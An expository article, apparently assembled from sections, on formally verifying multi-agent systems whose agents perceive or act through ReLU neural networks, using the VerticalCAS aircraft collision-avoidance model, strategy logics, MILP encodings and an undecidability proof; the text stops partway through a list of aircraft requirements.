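# Verifying multi-agent systems with neural network components: what agents can bring about and what they know

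## What is being verified, and the ideas the method rests on

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software, that a system has a property its designers want. A multi-agent system is a collection of agents, such as robots, vehicles or programs, that act in a shared environment and affect one another through it. When engineers have programmed every agent, software can often verify such a system. Verification is harder when some agents use trained neural networks to perceive or act, because thousands of numerical weights determine a network's behaviour, rather than rules a person could read.

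In one example, two aircraft that may collide each carry VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that gives the pilot one of nine advisories every second, such as "clear of conflict" or "do not climb". A neural network scores the nine advisories based on the relative altitude of the aircraft, their climb rates and the time left until they lose horizontal separation, and the pilot receives the advisory with the highest score. If the pilot's climb rate does not yet comply, the pilot chooses one of the accelerations that the advisory permits. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, asks whether the pilot of one aircraft (the ownship) can ensure that the two are more than 100 feet apart vertically after a given number of seconds, whatever the pilot of the other aircraft (the intruder) does.

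Designers put networks in this role partly to save memory. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020) reports that the original lookup tables for ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft, take up 2 GB, and the networks that approximate them take up 2.4 MB.

Simulated flights cannot settle the question about the two pilots. Altitude is a real number, so even the four-foot bands of relative altitude from which the experiments start contain infinitely many starting states, and each simulation tests only one. The network may switch to a different advisory between two altitudes that a tester has tried. The intruder's pilot also has choices. If each pilot can choose between two accelerations, every second has four possible outcomes, and three seconds give 64 possible flights from a single start. A flight may end safely only because of what the intruder's pilot happened to choose.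 A proof has to show that, from every start, the ownship's pilot can make a choice each second that works whatever the intruder's pilot does at the same moment. Test sets give statistical guarantees at most, according to *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018).

### Agents, states and runs

The model underneath is the interpreted system, which researchers in logic and distributed computing developed in the 1980s and 1990s to reason about what the parts of a system know. In the version that Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, present, each agent i has

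- a set of local states Lᵢ, where a local state is everything the agent has access to at a given moment,
- a set of actions Actᵢ,
- a protocol Pᵢ, a function from local states to sets of actions, which says what the agent may do in each local state.

The environment is everything outside the agents, and it has its own states, actions and protocol. A global state (l₁, …, lₙ, lₑ) lists the local state of every agent and of the environment. At each step, all the agents and the environment choose actions that their protocols allow, and these actions together determine the next global state. A run, or path, is a sequence of global states in which each state follows from the previous one by such a step.

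In the aircraft example, a pilot's local state consists of the aircraft's own climb rate and the latest advisory, while the relative altitude is part of the environment. The network maps the new situation to the next advisory, which is the agent's percept. The system is a closed loop because the pilots' actions change the situation, which in turn changes the next advisory. An interpreted system in which neural networks produce the agents' percepts in this way is called a neural interpreted system.

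### Questions about time, ability and knowledge

Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a formula φ, which expresses the property, is true in a model M of the system (in symbols, M ⊨ φ). If the model has finitely many states, a program can in principle explore all of them. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and much model checking research since the early 1990s has gone into coping with this "state explosion".

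The simplest formulas concern time. A global state can have several successors, so the runs from it form a tree. Branching-time logic has the operators A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"), which combine with X ("at the next step"), G ("always") and F ("at some point"). AG safe means that the system stays safe forever on every path, and EF collision means that some path leads to a collision. X^k means "after k steps". For the aircraft, AX^3 safe is too strict because it requires safety after three seconds even if the ownship's pilot makes the worst choices that the advisories permit. EX^3 safe requires only that some combination of choices leads to safety, and that combination may depend on the intruder cooperating.

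The missing operator comes from *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, a 2002 article by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman on systems whose parts have different controllers. The formula ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ means that the group of agents Γ can bring about φ at step k, whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues explain it as a game in which one player makes all of Γ's choices and an opponent makes all the others. The formula is true if the first player has a winning strategy.

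In one of their examples, process a controls a variable x and process b controls a variable y. Both variables start false, and at each step a process may leave its variable alone or switch it to true. At the start, EX(x and y) is true because both processes might switch at once. ⟪a⟫X x is also true, since b can't stop a from switching x. ⟪a⟫X(x and y) is false because b may leave y alone, but ⟪a, b⟫X(x and y) is true. If Γ contains everyone, including the environment, the opponent has no choices and ⟪Γ⟫ amounts to the older operator "on some path". If Γ is empty, the opponent makes every choice and ⟪Γ⟫ amounts to the older operator "on all paths".

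For the aircraft, the question becomes whether ⟪own⟫X^3 safe holds. What this formula implies about a real pilot depends on which strategies are allowed. A pilot who sees only a climb rate and an advisory cannot react to a difference in altitude that shows up in neither. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015), a paper on the model checker of that name, therefore distinguishes uniform from non-uniform strategies. A uniform strategy prescribes the same action wherever the agent's local state is the same. A non-uniform strategy may prescribe different actions in those cases, which lets an agent succeed by what amounts to guessing.

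Local states are also used to define knowledge. Agent i knows φ in a global state g, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true in every possible global state in which i has the same local state as in g. Knowing φ in this sense means only that the information the agent has access to rules out φ being false, and doesn't imply that the agent has an inner life.

Lomuscio and Penczek illustrate it with the dining cryptographers. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner anonymously, either one of them or the US National Security Agency. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she sees are the same or different, but one who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid. A cryptographer who did not pay then knows that one of the other two did,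 but not which one, because her local state is the same in either case. With eight cryptographers the model has about 10^36 states, and they report that model checkers can handle it.

In the aircraft model, the pilot's local state includes the climb rate and the advisory but not the altitude. The pilot therefore knows that the aircraft are safely apart only if they are safely apart in every possible state with the same climb rate and advisory. Whether this holds depends on the situations in which the network issues that advisory.

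### Networks as finitely many linear cases

Listing states one by one, even in a compact form, does not work when altitudes and climb rates are real numbers. The alternative depends on the kind of network. A feed-forward network passes numbers through successive layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with 0, and the node is called active in the first case and inactive in the second.

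Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use as their running example a network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y. Weights of 1 and −1 into the hidden nodes, and again of 1 and −1 out of them, give

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x = 3, the first node gives 3 and the second gives 0, so y = 3. For x = −2, the first gives 0 and the second gives 2, so y = −2. The output always equals the input, and two cases are enough to prove this for the infinitely many inputs. If x ≥ 0, the second node gives 0 and y = x − 0 = x. If x < 0, the first node gives 0 and y = 0 − (−x) = x.

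The same treatment works for any ReLU network. Once we fix which nodes are active, the network computes an ordinary linear function, so the network as a whole is piecewise-linear, meaning linear on each of finitely many regions. Verification is difficult because there can be so many regions. With n nodes, there are up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive nodes. Each network in the two-aircraft study has seven hidden layers of 45 nodes, 315 in all, and 2^315 has 95 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. In their experiments, though, the search could ignore many of the nodes and had to split into cases on only some of the others.

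### Mixed-integer programs, soundness and completeness

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear constraints over variables, some of which may take any real value and some only whole-number values. A solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints, in which case the program is feasible, or shows that none exist. A whole-number variable δ restricted to 0 or 1 works as a switch. For example, the constraint x = 3 + 2δ forces x to be either 3 or 5. Adding x ≥ 4 leaves only x = 5, while adding x ≤ 2 instead leaves no solution.

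A ReLU node is either active or inactive, so one binary variable per node is enough to write a whole network as a MILP. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, showed that this translation is exact. If linear constraints describe a set of inputs and a set of outputs, the MILP is feasible if and only if some input in the first set produces an output in the second. To verify a property, one chooses the output set to contain the outputs that violate it. If the MILP is infeasible, the property is proved, and if it has a solution, that solution is a concrete violation.

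In their 2018 work, Akintunde and colleagues obtained both answers for one controller, a network that applies a torque to a pendulum to keep it upright. They considered starting states in which the pendulum leans left and is moving further left at an angular velocity of at most 0.18, and asked whether that velocity could reach 0.20 one step later. The solver found a case in which it did, with the network pushing slightly in the wrong direction. For the mirror-image range on the right, the program was infeasible, so the fault cannot occur from any of the infinitely many starting states there. A designer could use the violation on the left to produce more training examples.

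A verification procedure is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Many procedures are sound but incomplete. For example, if the last weight of the two-node network is changed from −1 to 1, the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x. For x between −1 and 1, the output is at most 1. A quick method that bounds each node separately gives an upper bound of 1 for each node, and therefore 2 for the output. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. An exact case analysis can prove it, because it takes into account that the two nodes cannot both be large at once. *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros's overview of the work at Imperial College London, reports that incomplete methods scale better to large networks and that the bounds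 they compute can also help complete methods.

The guarantee applies only to the model of the system. The pendulum's equations of motion contain a sine, which is not piecewise-linear, so Akintunde and colleagues trained additional networks to approximate the non-linear parts. If the approximation is inaccurate, a property proved of the model might not hold for the pendulum.

### From programmed agents to neural ones

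Before 2018 the two halves of this method existed separately. Model checkers such as MCMAS could handle time, ability and knowledge in a single formula, but Lomuscio and colleagues built MCMAS for agents with finitely many states and hand-written behaviour. From 2017 verifiers could prove properties of trained ReLU networks, but only in isolation. Katz and colleagues, for instance, proved that prototype ACAS Xu networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, but the proof did not cover how one advisory alters the flight and hence the next advisory. Work of this kind continues, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. In 2018 the pendulum study, by a group at Imperial College London, verified a closed loop of one neural agent and an environment that responds to each action in exactly one way. Its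 check of the states reachable after a fixed number of steps was sound and complete. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) gave the agent a memory in the form of a recurrent network. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) let the environment respond to the same action in several ways. Runs then branch, so the "on all paths" and "on some path" operators become useful, but only up to a fixed number of steps, because the problem is undecidable without such a limit. The test case was VerticalCAS, with advisories for one aircraft and an intruder in level flight. By this time other groups were also analysing closed loops, mostly with incomplete methods and always to check safety. Later in 2020, the two-aircraft study by Akintunde and colleagues gave the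 intruder its own networks and pilot. It also added the ability operators and divided each agent into a neural part that perceives and a programmed part that determines which actions are open to it.

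## Modelling agents that perceive or act through neural networks

A neural network in a closed loop can either be the agent's whole policy, which maps the situation to an action, or supply only the agent's perception and leave the rest to programmed rules. A modeller must first decide which, because it affects whose choices the model contains. In 2020 the group at Imperial College London modelled VerticalCAS both ways.

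### The network as policy

The first model is a neural agent operating on a non-deterministic environment, which Akintunde and colleagues abbreviate to NANES. It consists of

- a set S of environment states, each a list of real numbers,
- a set Act of actions, also lists of real numbers,
- a protocol function prot from S to Act, which one or more ReLU networks compute,
- a transition function tₑ, which takes a state and an action and returns a finite set of possible next states,
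- a set I of initial states.

The agent has no memory, and its network gives exactly one action in each state. All the uncertainty about the future comes from tₑ. A state s′ can follow s if it belongs to tₑ(s, prot(s)).

In the one-aircraft model, the action is the advisory, so the agent is the avoidance system and the pilot is part of the environment. For each advisory, tₑ returns three next states, one for each acceleration the pilot might choose. The operator "on some path" expresses what the pilot can achieve as long as nobody else has a choice. It no longer does so once the intruder also has a pilot, because tₑ would then combine both pilots' choices in a single set of next states.

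### The network as perception

A neural interpreted system (NIS) keeps the choices apart. Akintunde and colleagues define each agent a by five components:

- a set of local states Lₐ = Prvₐ × Perₐ, so that each local state is a pair of a private state and a percept,
- an observation function obsₐ, which computes a new percept from the agent's local state and the environment's state,
- a finite set of actions Actₐ,
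- a protocol protₐ, which gives at least one permitted action for every local state,
- a local transition function trₐ, which computes the next private state from the local state and the actions that everyone has just taken.

The environment is the same as in any interpreted system and has no percepts. The modeller completes the definition of the system by adding the initial global states and a labelling function, which lists the global states in which each basic proposition, such as "safe", is true.

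Only obsₐ contains neural networks. The rest of the agent is ordinary program logic, as in a car that interprets camera images with a network and computes the steering angle with a program. SAIL, the Imperial group's software site, reflects this division by offering one tool for agents controlled by networks and an extension for agents that perceive through networks. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, uses an agent that perceives through networks as a template for systems with any number of agents.

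A MILP can represent the system exactly only if all these functions are piecewise-linear and linear constraints describe the initial states.

One step of a NIS runs as follows.

1. Every agent chooses an action that its protocol permits in its current local state. The environment does the same, and all of them act at once.
2. Each agent updates its private state and, for the moment, keeps its old percept.
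3. The environment moves to its next state.
4. Each agent's network computes a new percept from the updated private state, the old percept and the new environment state.

Because perception comes last, a percept can affect events only from the next step on. Whether the aircraft are safe after one second therefore depends on the advisories in the initial state, not on what the networks compute during that second. In a NANES the network acts first, so its output affects events immediately.

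### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an agent stands on a line at position x, somewhere between 0.5 and 1.4. The position belongs to the environment. The agent stores nothing, so its private state never changes and its local state amounts to its percept. The perception network has two hidden nodes and computes

y = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2).

The output y is 0 up to x = 1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 2 and stays there. The percept is "far" if y is at least 0.5, which happens when x is at least 1.5, and "near" otherwise. This threshold is a separate rule applied to the network's output. The result jumps at x = 1.5 but is constant on either side, so it is still piecewise-linear.

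The protocol permits two actions, L and R, with either percept. L changes the position to x − 1 and R changes it to x + 1. The environment has a single action, which does nothing. A position is safe if x < 0.1 or x > 1.9.

Suppose x = 1.2. Then y = 0.2, so the percept is "near". The agent chooses R, its private state stays the same, and the environment moves to x = 2.2. The network now outputs 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the new percept is "far", and the position is safe. If the agent had chosen L, it would have ended at x = 0.2, which is not safe, and the percept would have been "near".

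| Starting x | Percept | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | near | −0.4, near, safe | 1.6, far, not safe |
| 1.0 | near | 0.0, near, safe | 2.0, far, safe |
| 1.2 | near | 0.2, near, not safe | 2.2, far, safe |

L leads to safety from every starting position below 1.1, and R from every one above 0.9, so at least one of them works wherever the agent starts. But the agent's local state is the same over the whole starting range. If the modeller had made x part of the private state, the agent would have access to its exact position and would hardly need the network. In choosing which variables are private, the modeller makes a claim about what the agent has access to, and later answers about ability and knowledge depend on that claim.

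The same network could also serve as a policy, with action L when y is below 0.5 and R otherwise, which would leave the agent no choice of action. The agent would then go left from every starting position and reach safety only from those below 1.1.

### The two-aircraft model

Akintunde and colleagues call their two-aircraft model VCAS[2]. The environment's state is (h, v_own, v_int, τ), where h is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, between −3,000 and 3,000 feet and positive when the intruder is higher. The climb rates of the ownship and the intruder are v_own and v_int, and τ is the number of seconds, at most 40, until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. In each pilot's local state, the climb rate is the private state and the latest advisory is the percept.

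Each aircraft carries nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, so the previous percept determines which network computes the new one. The ownship's networks take (h, v_own, v_int, τ) as input, and the intruder's take (−h, v_int, v_own, τ), which describes the same encounter from the intruder's point of view.

If the pilots choose accelerations a_own and a_int, the state one second later is

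h′ = h − (v_own − v_int) − ½(a_own − a_int)
v_own′ = v_own + a_own
v_int′ = v_int + a_int
τ′ = τ − 1.

A pilot whose climb rate already complies with the advisory can only choose an acceleration of 0. Akintunde and colleagues list eleven accelerations (0, ±3.0, ±7.33, ±9.33, ±9.7 and ±11.7 ft/s²) and set the action choice factor to 2, but do not specify which accelerations each advisory permits.

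The original VerticalCAS work gives ranges. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) introduced the system in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* and changed the accelerations later that year in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

| Advisory | Target climb rate (ft/min) | Acceleration, March 2019 (ft/s²) | Acceleration, December 2019 (ft/s²) |
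|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | none | −4.0 to 4.0 | −10.7 to 10.7 |
| Do not climb | 0 or less | −10.7 to −8.05 | −16.1 to −8.33 |
| Do not descend | 0 or more | 8.05 to 10.7 | 8.33 to 16.1 |
| Descend | −1,500 or less | −10.7 to −8.05 | −16.2 to −8.33 |
| Climb | 1,500 or more | 8.05 to 10.7 | 8.33 to 16.2 |
| Strengthen descent (two advisories) | −1,500 or −2,500, or less | −10.7 | −16.2 to −10.7 |
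| Strengthen climb (two advisories) | 1,500 or 2,500, or more | 10.7 | 10.7 to 16.2 |

The larger values in VCAS[2] form two pairs: 7.33 and 9.33, with midpoint 8.33, and 9.7 and 11.7, with midpoint 10.7. In the December version, 8.33 is the weakest response allowed to an ordinary advisory, and 10.7 is the weakest allowed to a strengthened one. The pairs therefore probably apply to those two kinds of advisory, and ±3.0 to "clear of conflict". If so, a pilot in VCAS[2] may respond a little more weakly than either 2019 version allows, and can never respond with the 16 ft/s² that the later version allows.

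In the experiments, h starts in a four-foot band around −30, 10, 50 or 90. The ownship is descending at 5 ft/s, the intruder is climbing at 5 ft/s, τ is 25, and both advisories are "clear of conflict". Akintunde and colleagues describe all four bands as potentially dangerous because the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically. But the vertical gap is closing only in the band around −30. In the other three, the intruder is above the ownship, and the gap widens by 10 feet every second even if neither pilot accelerates.

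If h = −30, the ownship's pilot accelerates upwards at 3 ft/s² and the intruder's pilot accelerates downwards at 3 ft/s², then h′ = −30 + 10 − 3 = −23. The climb rates become −2 and 2, and τ becomes 24. The ownship's "clear of conflict" network receives (−23, −2, 2, 24) and the intruder's receives (23, 2, −2, 24). Their outputs determine what the pilots may do in the next second.

### Feet per second or feet per minute

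Akintunde and colleagues describe VCAS[2] as having climb rates from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per second, but the unit should be feet per minute, as in Julian and Kochenderfer's first version. 2,500 feet per second is about 1,700 miles per hour, roughly twice the speed of sound, while 2,500 feet per minute is only about 42 feet per second. The description of the one-aircraft model contains the same error, with advisories to climb at 1,500 feet per second.

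A wrong label is harmless if all three parts of the program that use the climb rate use the right numbers. The transition equations need it in feet per second, because they add accelerations in ft/s² over one-second steps. A violation that Akintunde and colleagues found in the one-aircraft model confirms that the equations use the right unit. The ownship starts with a climb rate of −22.5, accelerates upwards at 8.05 ft/s² for three seconds and ends with a climb rate of 1.65, with the intruder 97.7 feet below. The equations reproduce these figures to within a hundredth of a foot if −22.5 is in feet per second.

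The compliance test has to compare climb rates in the same unit. If a program compared a rate in feet per second with the 1,500 feet per minute of a "climb" advisory without converting, it would never count the pilot as complying, and the pilot would go on accelerating. The networks' inputs have to be in the units used in their training data.

The developers of JuliaReach, a toolbox for computing reachable states, re-implemented the one-aircraft model. Their *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)* multiplies the climb rate by 60 for the compliance test, but for the network input it leaves the rate unconverted and divides it by 5,000, the width of the range from −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min. If the networks were trained on feet per minute, a descent of 1,170 ft/min reaches them as one of 19.5 ft/min, and they score the advisories for an aircraft in almost level flight. The code alone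 does not show which unit the training data used. A participant in the online thread for Botoeva's *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, which offered the model to other verification groups, had earlier asked about input scaling, and Botoeva pointed to a simulation script.

VCAS[2] may not have this problem. Its networks resemble those in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019), which also have four inputs and 45 nodes per layer, but six hidden layers where VCAS[2] has seven. The 2019 networks take climb rates in feet per second, up to 100.

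A solver cannot detect this kind of mistake, because a proof about a network with wrongly scaled inputs is still a correct proof about the program. Comparing simulated flights with the original system can reveal the mistake.

### Pilots with a handful of responses

Julian and colleagues describe VerticalCAS as highly simplified and note that it is not the ACAS Xa system that will fly on real aircraft. The Imperial models simplify it further, most visibly by limiting pilots' responses to two or three accelerations instead of a continuous range.

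In the one-aircraft model, the choice of acceleration can change the verification result. The violation from −22.5 ft/s occurs at g/4, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is the weakest of the three permitted accelerations. JuliaReach's published run uses only the middle value, 7g/24, and reports the same starting states as safe for ten seconds. With that acceleration and a steady advisory to climb, the ownship levels out sooner and stays at least 102.8 feet from the intruder's altitude at every whole second.

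Including both ends of the range helps, but the model can still miss behaviours. An acceleration in between may take the aircraft to an altitude at which the network switches to another advisory, and neither extreme need pass through that altitude. For questions about ability, the effect of leaving out accelerations depends on which aircraft loses them. Removing options from the intruder makes it easier for the ownship's pilot to succeed, so a property that holds in the model may fail in reality. Removing options from the ownship makes it harder, so a property that fails in the model may hold in reality.

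Modellers accept this because each extra option multiplies the number of sequences to check. Over five seconds, two options per pilot give 1,024 sequences of joint choices, and three give 59,049. Even with two options, some of the VCAS[2] checks exceeded their one-hour limit.

Julian and Kochenderfer keep the continuous range by giving up exactness. They divided the possible states into 3.65 million cells and used the Reluplex verifier to find which advisories the network could issue anywhere in each cell, which took 175 hours of processor time. They then marked every cell that the aircraft could reach under any permitted acceleration. Starting from all the cells at τ = 40 with the advisory "clear of conflict", they found that no marked cell at τ = 0 was within 100 feet vertically, so no near-collision is possible under their assumptions. The method covers infinitely many responses, but a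 marked cell may be one that no real flight reaches, so an overlap with the unsafe region does not prove a fault. The method also assumes the worst case for every choice, so it cannot express what one pilot could achieve by choosing well. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead treats the aircraft's motion as random and computes probabilities.

Real pilots also take time to react, whereas the pilots in VCAS[2] respond to each advisory immediately. Julian and Kochenderfer could no longer guarantee safety when they allowed a delay of up to three seconds. In their example, an ownship slightly below the intruder receives an advisory to descend, but its pilot keeps climbing for a few seconds and ends up above the intruder. VerticalCAS then advises a climb as the pilot starts the descent advised earlier. This can repeat until the aircraft nearly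 collide. Allowing the advisory to reverse only once restored the guarantee. A NIS could also represent delay, since a pilot's private state can store the last few advisories and the protocol can permit a response to any of them.

### Physics that is not piecewise-linear

The vertical motion in VCAS[2] needs no approximation, because its equations are linear once the pilots' choices are fixed. The model does simplify the countdown, τ, which Julian and colleagues define as the horizontal distance beyond 500 feet divided by the aircraft's closing speed. This countdown falls by exactly one each second only if the closing speed stays constant, so the model excludes turns and changes of speed. In HorizontalCAS, a companion system in which aircraft avoid each other by turning, the equations of motion are nonlinear because they contain sines and cosines.

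As in the pendulum study, a NIS can only approximate such motion. Akintunde and colleagues correctly reply that a network can make the approximation as precise as one likes, but a modeller cannot tell from this how large a particular trained network's error is.

Upper and lower bounds avoid the difficulty. One of Julian and Kochenderfer's test problems is a car that has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to leave it. The car's equation of motion contains a cosine. For each small cell of positions and speeds, they used the smallest and largest values of the cosine in that cell, so the true motion always lies within the computed range. They proved that the car reaches the top from every start as long as random disturbances to its control input stay below 0.25. In simulations with the worst disturbances they tried, the car still reached the top with disturbances up to 0.5.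 Part of the difference comes from the looseness of the bounds, and smaller cells could reduce it.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion. Earlier work in that logic had proved a set of aircraft avoidance manoeuvres safe, so the paper only has to check that the network stays within that set. The check succeeded for the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", taking about 20 minutes for each. It also found that a network could unsafely reverse its advice, telling the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more and then to descend at the same rate.

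### "Safe" as a difference in altitude

A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In VCAS[2], "safe" means only that h is above 100 or below −100. The experiments start at τ = 25 and cover at most five seconds, so the aircraft are still at least 20 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the check ends. The check can therefore count a state as unsafe when there is no near-collision, and a safe state after five seconds does not rule out a near-collision later. Akintunde and colleagues defend short checks as a way to find "shallow bugs", which are faults that appear within a few steps of the start.

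Julian and colleagues look further ahead. They call an advisory "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, the strongest available reversal or strengthening can still prevent a collision. They assume the worst case for horizontal motion, in which the aircraft may never regain separation once they lose it. They then searched for situations in which a network gives an advisory that is not safeable although a safeable one exists, and found 3,957 of them in 42,032 queries. A piecewise-linear version of this definition could define the label "safe" in a NIS. The safeable regions have curved boundaries, which Julian and colleagues had to replace with straight segments before Reluplex could use them.

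### Cameras instead of numbers

The networks in VCAS[2] receive four exact numbers. A car or drone with a camera receives many thousands of pixel values, which depend on the light, the weather and the appearance of everything in view. The definition of a NIS allows camera input in principle, since obsₐ may be any piecewise-linear function from states to percepts. But obsₐ takes the state of the world as its input, so the modeller must also describe how that state produces an image, and no short set of equations does this.

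According to Akintunde and colleagues, much of the work on image networks checks whether noise in the input changes a classifier's output, but does not connect the classifier to an agent's decisions.

A modeller can add an image generator, a second network trained to turn a state into the image a camera would record there, and feed its output to the perception network. Extra inputs can represent lighting and other conditions. If both networks use ReLU nodes, their composition is also piecewise-linear and satisfies the definition of obsₐ unchanged. The MILP then has to represent the nodes of both networks, and the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may exclude those showing dirt on the lens or an unusual vehicle. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor performance in unfamiliar settings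 and vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs as well-known weaknesses of learned robot policies. A generator trained on ordinary scenes is unlikely to produce the images that expose these weaknesses.

A simpler option is to leave out the image and let the sensor report each quantity with a limited error. Julian and Kochenderfer include sensor error in their later reachability analysis. In a NIS, the environment could choose the error. The environment in VCAS[2] has only one dummy action, but with several actions it could choose among a few error values each second, though this would increase branching. The modeller would still need measurements from outside the model to show that the real camera and its network stay within the assumed error.

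## Stating what agents can bring about

The formula ⟪own⟫X^3 safe concerns a single moment, three seconds after the start. A designer might prefer to know whether the pilot can eventually reach safety, or stay safe forever. No algorithm can answer such questions for every system with a neural agent, so the Imperial group restricts its formulas to a fixed number of steps.

### Why "eventually" is undecidable

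Akintunde and colleagues proved this for a very simple system with one neural agent and a deterministic environment. The formula is AF α, which means that α, a linear inequality, is true at some point on every path.

Their proof uses Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer with finitely many internal states, a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the internal state and the symbol under the head determine, through a fixed table, which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which internal state comes next. No algorithm can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine halts. If a neural system can imitate any Turing machine, no algorithm can decide AF α either.

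The difficulty is to fit a tape of unlimited length into a fixed number of variables, and the proof does so by storing the tape in the digits of two real numbers. The tape symbols are 0, 1 and 2. The system's state consists of the internal state q, the symbol σ under the head, and two numbers ω_l and ω_r, whose decimal digits list the cells to the left and right of the head, nearest first. Suppose the tape reads 1 2 1 0 2 and the head is on the middle cell. Then ω_l = 0.21, σ = 1 and ω_r = 0.02. If the machine writes a 2 and moves right, the new values are

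ω_l′ = (2 + ω_l) / 10 = 0.221
σ′ = the integer part of 10ω_r = 0
ω_r′ = 10ω_r − σ′ = 0.2.

These values describe the tape 1 2 2 0 2 with the head on the fourth cell, as they should. A move to the left works the same way with the two numbers swapped.

Multiplying and dividing by 10 are linear, and the machine's finite table adds only finitely many cases. A small ReLU network can also compute the integer part of 10ω_r, even though the integer part jumps and the network's output changes continuously. Since every digit is 0, 1 or 2, 10ω_r is always between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23, and the network can be constant on each of these ranges and rise in the gaps between them. If the halting state has the highest number, n, then α can be the inequality q > n − 1, and AF α is true if and only if the machine halts.

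The environment can compute the whole update while the agent's network outputs a constant, or the network can compute it and the environment can copy the result. The problem therefore stays undecidable even if only the agent or only the environment is nonlinear.

The undecidability proof depends on real numbers with unlimited digits. A computer that stores four variables in 64 bits each has at most 2^256 states, so exhaustive search would settle the question in principle, but there are too many states to search in practice. Undecidability does not rule out proofs about particular systems either. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti verify some properties that have no time limit in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*.

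With a bound on the number of time steps, the problem is decidable but still hard. Akintunde and colleagues showed that checking bounded branching-time formulas is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking only that a system stays safe for k steps is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

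### Bounded CTL and bATL*

CTL is the branching-time logic with the operators "on all paths" and "on some path". Its bounded version, for systems with a single neural agent, has the grammar

φ ::= α | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | EX^k φ | AX^k φ.

A formula is either a linear inequality α over the state variables, such as h > 100, or a combination of smaller formulas by "or", "and" and the two path operators. The grammar needs no symbol for "not", because the negation of EX^k φ is AX^k applied to the negation of φ, so one can push a negation inwards until it reaches the inequalities. The inequalities must be strict (< or >), because the verifier searches for a violation and MILP solvers accept only non-strict inequalities. For example, the violation of h > 100 is h ≤ 100, which is non-strict.

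To say that the system is safe at each of the next k steps, one writes AX^1 safe ∧ … ∧ AX^k safe. Saying that every path reaches safety within k steps takes more care. Joining the same formulas with "or" would be too strict, because one path may be safe only after one step and another only after two. The bounded until operator solves this. A(φ U^k ψ) means that on every path ψ becomes true within k steps and φ holds until then. It is an abbreviation:

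A(φ U^1 ψ) = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ AX ψ)
A(φ U^k ψ) = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ AX A(φ U^(k−1) ψ)) for k > 1.

For neural interpreted systems, Akintunde and colleagues replace the path operators with operators for groups of agents. The resulting language, bATL*, has the grammar

φ ::= p | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ | ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ,

where p is a basic proposition and the group Γ may include the environment. Bounded until works as before, with ⟪Γ⟫ in place of A. The name comes from ATL*, a logic in which one strategic operator can govern any combination of temporal operators. In bATL* each strategic operator governs a single X^k.

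The operators ⟪Γ⟫ and ⟦Γ⟧ are duals, meaning that Γ cannot bring about φ at step k exactly when Γ cannot prevent ¬φ at step k. Akintunde and colleagues also paraphrase ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ as "φ will hold whatever Γ does", but this is stronger than their definition. The definition requires only that the other agents have a suitable response to each of Γ's actions, not that they choose it.

A system satisfies a formula if the formula is true in every initial state. The answer "false" therefore means only that the formula fails in at least one initial state.

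### Three requirements for the aircraft

- "The ownship's pilot can ensure that the aircraft are safely apart after k seconds, whatever the intruder's pilot does" becomes ⟪own⟫X^k safe.
- "The intruder's pilot cannot prevent the aircraft from being safely apart after k seconds" becomes ⟦int⟧X^k safe.
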